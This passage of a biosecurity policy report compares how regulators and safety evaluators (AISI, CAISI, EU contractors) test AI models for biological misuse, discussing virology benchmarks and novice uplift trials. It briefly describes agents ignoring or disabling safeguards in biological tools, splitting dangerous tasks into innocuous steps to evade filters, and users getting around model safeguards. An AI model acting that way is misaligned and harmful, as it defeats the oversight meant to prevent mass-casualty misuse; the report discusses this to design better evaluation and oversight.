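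They could also set a margin in advance and require the developer to show that the model stays within it. For example, a new model might have to be at most ten percentage points better than an older public one at harmless design tasks. The invented test from earlier, with 31 successes against 28 in 50 tasks, would not be enough, because its confidence interval reached 25 points. If both models really succeeded 60% of the time, the developer would need to test each on about 380 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing. Developers would then gain nothing from running a test too small to find a difference, as they would if they only had to report "no significant difference".

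The EMA published a 71-page opinion that includes the failed overlay study and the poor results for early fibrosis. It also released PathAI's evidence file and the company's answers to both rounds of questions. Advisers on a biological model would have to withhold hazardous results, but they could publish the question, the margin and the type of test, so that other scientists could criticise the method.

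Finding a willing applicant would be much harder. PathAI answered the committee's questions for 20 months because qualification would help it sell AIM-NASH. A university group that has posted its weights online has no such reason to cooperate. A company that sells access to a protein model might cooperate if drug companies preferred models with a favourable opinion. The Commission could first offer such opinions to companies that host their models, but it would then learn least about open models, which are the hardest to control.

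Assessors of biological models also lack a reference as good as the one for AIM-NASH. Expert consensus on liver slides is imperfect, but PathAI could obtain it for about 1,500 real cases without endangering anyone. Assessors of a virus model would have to use the harmless substitutes described earlier. A margin such as ten points would then apply only to the substitute task, and the assessors would still have to use their judgement about the danger itself.

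A context of use would protect people only if the developer could enforce it. AIM-NASH runs on PathAI's own platform, so the company knows which version its customers are using. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot enforce the intended use, so advisers would have to judge an open model by what a skilled person could modify it to do.

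## How the remit of general-purpose safety evaluators differs

The EMA judged AIM-NASH on evidence that its developer supplied. General-purpose safety evaluators run their own tests on the most capable language models, checking for many dangers, from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The main government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Commission has hired outside organisations to develop similar tests for the AI Office. These evaluators know a good deal about biology, but many of their biological tests are written questions, which a protein or genome model cannot answer.

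### The evaluators and their powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government but has no power over AI companies. It relies on their cooperation, which has given it access to several frontier models before release. *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, an AISI job advert that closed in September 2026, describes a chemical and biological risks team that includes machine-learning researchers, virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments.

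The government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (Reid, 2026) gives the sum in euros, but the article's dollar conversion and the government's figures for the same package both fit pounds.

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put it in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. Hopkins explains in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that CAISI does this under voluntary agreements. She wanted it to concentrate on pandemic-level risks and avoid running dozens of costly tests for lesser ones, as she thought the large AI companies were largely doing.

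In the EU, a consortium led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI won the part of a Commission tender on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio is responsible for biology, and the other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt its existing tests to the Commission's framework, write new ones for threats they miss, measure how human experts perform for comparison, and build the systems that run the tests. SecureBio is also responsible for quality assurance, so another member should check the tests it designed.

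The table compares these evaluators with the Advisory Group on Biosecurity proposed in the EU's Biotech Act.

| | Advisory Group (proposed) | AISI | CAISI | Commission's evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | AI models used in biology | Frontier models and, increasingly, biological ones | Mainly frontier models | Frontier models |
| Main question | Could a model cause serious biological harm? | What can models do, and do their safeguards work? | Do models threaten national security? | Do models make mass-casualty weapons easier to obtain? |
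| Who runs the tests | Nobody | Own staff, sometimes with outside laboratories | Own staff, with some tests from contractors | SecureBio and its partners |
| Access to models | No special access | By agreement, often before release | By voluntary agreement | Through the AI Office |
| Publication | Alerts go to officials | Institute chooses what to publish | Center chooses what to publish | Results go to the AI Office |
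| Legal effect | Commission and governments must respond | None of its own | None of its own | Evidence for the AI Office's decisions |

The Commission's evaluators have the most direct link to a regulator. The AI Office can use their results in an Article 92 evaluation, for which the Commission can demand access to the model. AISI and CAISI may learn more about a model before its release, but a company that dislikes their findings can release the model anyway. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access for independent evaluators in the United States varies by developer, that companies often decide what the evaluators may test, and that nobody has to act on the results. It proposes mandatory biological evaluations for models that the federal government buys or deploys, and legal protection for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems. SecureBio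 would gain business from such a rule, but its description of the present system is consistent with Pannu's testimony to Congress.

An evaluator without legal powers may still belong to a department that has them. In 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable, a general-purpose model, because officials feared that users could get around its safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to restore it. SecureBio says officials had raised their concerns in informal talks, and its account does not mention any role for CAISI. Test results agreed in advance would have given both sides a better basis for the decision.

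### Do any of them test specialised biological models?

AISI has extended its remit to specialised biological models. The advert described above is for a scientist to lead research into what such models, including those that predict molecular structures or design new molecules, could contribute to misuse. The scientist will compare computational results with published experiments and, where appropriate, commission laboratory work. They will also study whether safeguards for biological models work and choose which new models the institute should examine. A second advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, is for a virologist to help test frontier and specialised models.

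The adverts are good evidence of what AISI intends to do, but they contain no test results. A regulator in another country could not yet rely on AISI for an assessment of a particular protein model.

CAISI was further behind in December 2025, when Pannu testified that biological AI models had not received the testing that LLMs had. Earlier that year, Hopkins argued that a very small number of biological models deserved the same attention as frontier systems. She suggested choosing them by their training data, generality and ability to work with other models, as well as by their size. Her leading example was Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained with 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice as much as the largest ESM3. CAISI would then offer its help to the developers of the chosen models. It would have to do so early, because testing a model after publication cannot affect its release.

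According to Hopkins, Pannu had already evaluated the safety of Evo 2. If the EU's Scientific Panel ever examined that model, her knowledge would be valuable, but another member should lead the task, since it could involve criticising her work.

SecureBio says the Commission's contract is meant to ensure that frontier models are assessed consistently, and does not mention specialised biological models. The new tests SecureBio will write could in principle cover specialised models, but under the AI Act the AI Office would have little reason to ask for this unless a specialised model was part of the danger from a general-purpose one.

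### What a virology question set measures

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the ready-made tests that SecureBio will supply to the Commission. Virologists wrote its questions, which are about troubleshooting failed experiments, a skill researchers usually learn in the laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for the Beam model, explains that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures practical knowledge relevant to misuse, and a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through an attack.

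Hindustan Times reports that the test has 322 questions, while the Beam report gives 279, of which 172 need an image and 107 are text only. The most likely explanation is that SecureBio has revised the set. Two models' scores are directly comparable only if both models answered the same questions.

Experts score only about 22% on the test, which understates their knowledge because the marking is strict. They must pick out every correct statement from a list, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of a perfect answer on a list of six. By 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

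The related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. SecureBio combines several such tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index. Some newer models score lower on it than older models in the same family because they refuse to answer risky questions. An evaluator has to distinguish refusals from an inability to answer, since a user who gets past the safeguards will get the answers the model would otherwise refuse to give.

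Evaluators cannot give either test to a genome model. They would need the computational tasks and harmless substitutes described earlier, which a team skilled at writing chatbot questions may have no experience designing.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests also don't show whether a model's knowledge helps a person in practice. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on this question with Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Massachusetts (METR, 2026). OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

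*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use LLMs before learning which group they were in.

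The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to practise measuring small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no protocols. The participants also had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

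The main outcome was completing the three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so LLMs might have cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. If two more people in the LLM group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also points out how much one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

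The individual tasks give some evidence of a benefit. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also finished it about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, more people in the LLM group reached 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

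Experts had expected a much larger effect. In a companion survey, specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would finish the central tasks. They overestimated both the novices and the models. Expert advice still has value, but a regulator should give more weight to a good trial than to a panel's prediction of its outcome.

The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Its members include companies whose models the participants used, so it had an interest in the results. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main outcome before the trial began, which made it harder to switch to a more favourable one later.

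### A study on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger benefit in the same month. Scale AI, an AI company, and SecureBio ran the study with university partners, using eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered most of the written questions over two months, with LLMs for one task and without them for the next. Another 47 people with a technical background and some programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without LLMs.

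Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the percentages of correct answers. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large improvement.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
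|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial: all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Laboratory trial: cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Computer study: Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Computer study: Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Computer study: long virology problem | 53.4% | 58.2% |

On the long virology problem, both groups received the scientific paper it was based on. The researchers think this removed most of the need for help, because the novices did not have to find the paper themselves. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result deserves little weight.

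The novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four question sets where the two were compared. The comparison may overstate how well the novices did, because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs. The models usually did better alone than with a novice, who sometimes overruled a correct answer or failed to ask for the best one.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use, since 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But that figure would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards, even if none of their questions had triggered any. The study supports the narrower claim that safeguards did not stop novices from getting a great deal of help with these tasks.

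### Why the results differ

The two studies used many of the same models, so progress in AI between them cannot explain the difference. Chance explains part of it, because few people completed the laboratory tasks. But the researchers calculated that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. If LLMs had helped as much with the central tasks as with the written questions, the trial would probably have shown it.

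The form of the tasks matters more. The expert who writes a virology question has already noticed the problem, described it in technical language and listed the possible answers. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that the cells look unhealthy, work out what to ask, judge the answer and act on it with steady hands. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to handle a culture dish.

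A small benefit can also be hard to detect in a sequence of tasks. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, and an LLM raises it to 44%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 8.5%. That is between one and two extra people in a group of 77, too few for a trial of this size to distinguish from luck.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice was often an obstacle, as well as lack of manual skill. The models' advice on DNA assembly was particularly poor, recommending unsuitable fragments and methods, though a 2026 model gave the correct recommendations. Hong and colleagues had also found that people with LLMs requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

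This reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Better models can remove the errors that misled some participants, although they will not give a novice manual skill. Finding out how much difference removing those errors makes would require repeating the trial with current models.

### What the trials leave open about protein and genome models

Neither study provides much evidence about how dangerous a protein or genome model is. The participants asked language models for help with known procedures. In the laboratory trial they received the DNA sequences they needed, so nobody had to design a better virus or protein. The main worry about biological AI models is that they could help skilled people with that kind of design.

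A trial of novices could give false reassurance about a biological model. Most of the 153 participants would not have known what to do with Evo 2, so the trial would have found almost no uplift. An experienced virologist might get a great deal of help from the same model.

In a better trial, trained protein designers would solve harmless design problems with a new model and with the best older one, and researchers would then test the designs in a laboratory. Finding 150 such people would be hard, so the researchers could instead have each person alternate between the two models, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten novices, to make differences in skill matter less. Some questions would not require a trial. If a model produces designs with little help from its user, an evaluator can run the old and new models on the same problems and compare the results.

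The trials do help assess one kind of biological model, a language model that a company has trained further on biological data. Such a model can both explain procedures and design sequences, so an evaluator would need a novice trial to test the explanations and an expert comparison to test the designs.

### An agent that operates a design tool

The division between general and biological models is hardest to maintain when a general model operates a biological one. An AI agent built on a general-purpose model can choose a protein-design tool, prepare its inputs, run it and interpret the results. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that such combinations may have capabilities that would not show up in tests of the agent or the tool alone, and asked for evaluations of the two together.

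Invented figures show how separate tests could miss the danger. Suppose biologists who cannot program attempt 50 harmless design tasks under four conditions:

| | Without the design tool | With the design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 2 successes | 5 successes |
| With the agent | 6 successes | 24 successes |

An evaluator of general models would find that the agent adds four successes, and a panel of biologists would find that the tool adds three. People with neither succeed twice, so if the benefits added up, people with both would succeed nine times. They succeed 24 times, so the other 15 successes come from using the agent and the tool together. Both bodies could therefore measure correctly and still report a small effect.

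The agent might also undermine safeguards that the tool's developer relied on. According to the Frontier Model Forum, agents may be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. Early experiments suggest that an agent may ignore or disable a safeguard inside a biological tool. A developer who has carefully safeguarded a protein model cannot solve this problem alone, because the agent belongs to another company.

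Agents also need different monitoring from chatbots. A chatbot's safety filter can look for a dangerous question, but an agent may spread a dangerous task over many ordinary steps, such as downloading a public dataset, writing a short program, running a protein tool and ranking the results. No single step would look alarming, so the agent's developer would have to monitor the whole sequence.

AISI's remit best covers the combination of an AI agent and a biological tool, because its biological team is meant to evaluate both frontier and specialised models. AISI can get access to the agent by agreement with the company, and it can often download the tool. CAISI could include biological tools in its tests of an agent, but it would need a voluntary agreement with the developer to examine an unpublished tool.

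In the EU, which body could raise an alert depends on whether the risk comes from the general-purpose model behind the agent or from the tool the agent uses. The Scientific Panel could send an alert about the model and include evidence of what it can do with the tool. The Advisory Group, if lawmakers create it, could send one about the tool. The AI Office would have legal powers only over the general-purpose model. It could ask the company to limit the agent's use of certain tools to known laboratories, but the tool would stay online. That might be enough if no other agent could operate the tool equally well, but it would achieve very little if someone could run an open general-purpose model on their own computer with the same tool.

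The two EU bodies should therefore agree on who will lead before such a case arises. The Scientific Panel is the better choice when a company hosts the agent, because the AI Office can act on the panel's advice. The Advisory Group would be better when both parts are already public and the remaining options are vaccines, controls on DNA orders and other defences. Whichever body leads will need the other's specialists.

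The Frontier Model Forum believes that no single organisation can manage these risks and that some AI companies are well placed to evaluate them. A company does know its own agent best, but the forum represents those companies, and a regulator should not accept their tests as a substitute for independent ones. A company also has little reason to publicise a dangerous combination if the simplest remedy would be to restrict its own product.

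### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 to build defences against disease. According to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will initially help detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Testing AI models for misuse remains AISI's job. The government's description also mentions preventing threats but does not include such testing in the lab's work, though the description in Hindustan Times might suggest otherwise.

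The lab will be an independent nonprofit organisation with close ties to the British agencies for public health, animal health and defence science. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing resources and access to its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Because the companies are giving services instead of cash, the lab would struggle to replace either one if their relationship broke down. This would be a poor arrangement for judging whether the companies' models are safe, though it is reasonable for developing vaccines.

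The lab is expected to advise one regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It will help the MHRA plan for emergencies and will inform its approach to AI-designed medicines. This work could help the MHRA assess an antibody that a protein model proposed, but it gives the lab no role in deciding whether anyone should release the model. The lab will also have its own scientific advisory committee, but the government had not yet announced details.

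The lab's knowledge could still help AISI. Basecamp Research, a British company, will give the lab access to its biological AI models, and Google DeepMind will look to provide access to some of its specialised science models. Lab staff will learn what these models can do by using them every day. The government should let staff share this knowledge with AISI, although a company might be less willing to give the lab access if the lab also reported to an evaluator.

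### One body or several

There is a strong case for one combined testing body. General-purpose models can increasingly design proteins, and their agents can operate specialised tools, so two testing organisations would soon duplicate each other's work or argue over who should do it. One body could run all four conditions in the example above. It would also need fewer biologists, and a small company would have only one organisation to deal with. RAND complains that oversight of biological tools is fragmented between countries and institutions, with no global observatory devoted to them. Adding another small body would do little to reduce that fragmentation.

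However, a combined body might neglect biology when another danger seems more urgent. The EU's Scientific Panel announced no specifically biological topic for its special meeting in October 2026, which was sensible after that summer's incidents. But a protein model can become dangerous in a year when most people are worried about cyberattacks, and a body that covers only biology is more likely to notice.

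A separate advisory body can also recruit people whom an evaluator cannot. AISI's new scientist has to live in the UK, work in its London office at least three days a week and pass a security check that normally requires about ten years of British residence. These conditions make sense for someone who will handle sensitive tests, but they exclude most of the world's protein designers, many of whom would be willing to advise for a few days a year.

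The UK has had a field-specific adviser. According to the government's page on the *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council*, the council brought together academics and industry figures from 2023 to advise on biosecurity risks and responsible behaviour. The government renamed it the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel in January 2025 and now lists the council as closed. AISI's biologists can test a model, but as government employees they are not a substitute for outside scientists who can tell ministers that a test was badly designed.

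The best arrangement is probably a single testing organisation with separate expert advisers. Evaluators need to run agents and biological tools together, using secure computers and laboratory partners that would be wasteful to duplicate. Specialists who did not write the tests should help decide what the results mean for a particular virus or protein. They would be more likely to notice that a harmless substitute was too easy, or that the testers had given a model the wrong data.

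The European Commission could move towards this without a new law. It could ask SecureBio's consortium to cover agents with biological tools in the new tests the consortium is due to write, since at least the agents come under the AI Act. The Commission could then show the results to the biosecurity specialists on the Scientific Panel before the AI Office decides what to do. If the Advisory Group is set up, the Commission could share the results with it too, so that both groups would at least start from the same evidence and a developer would have to arrange access only once.
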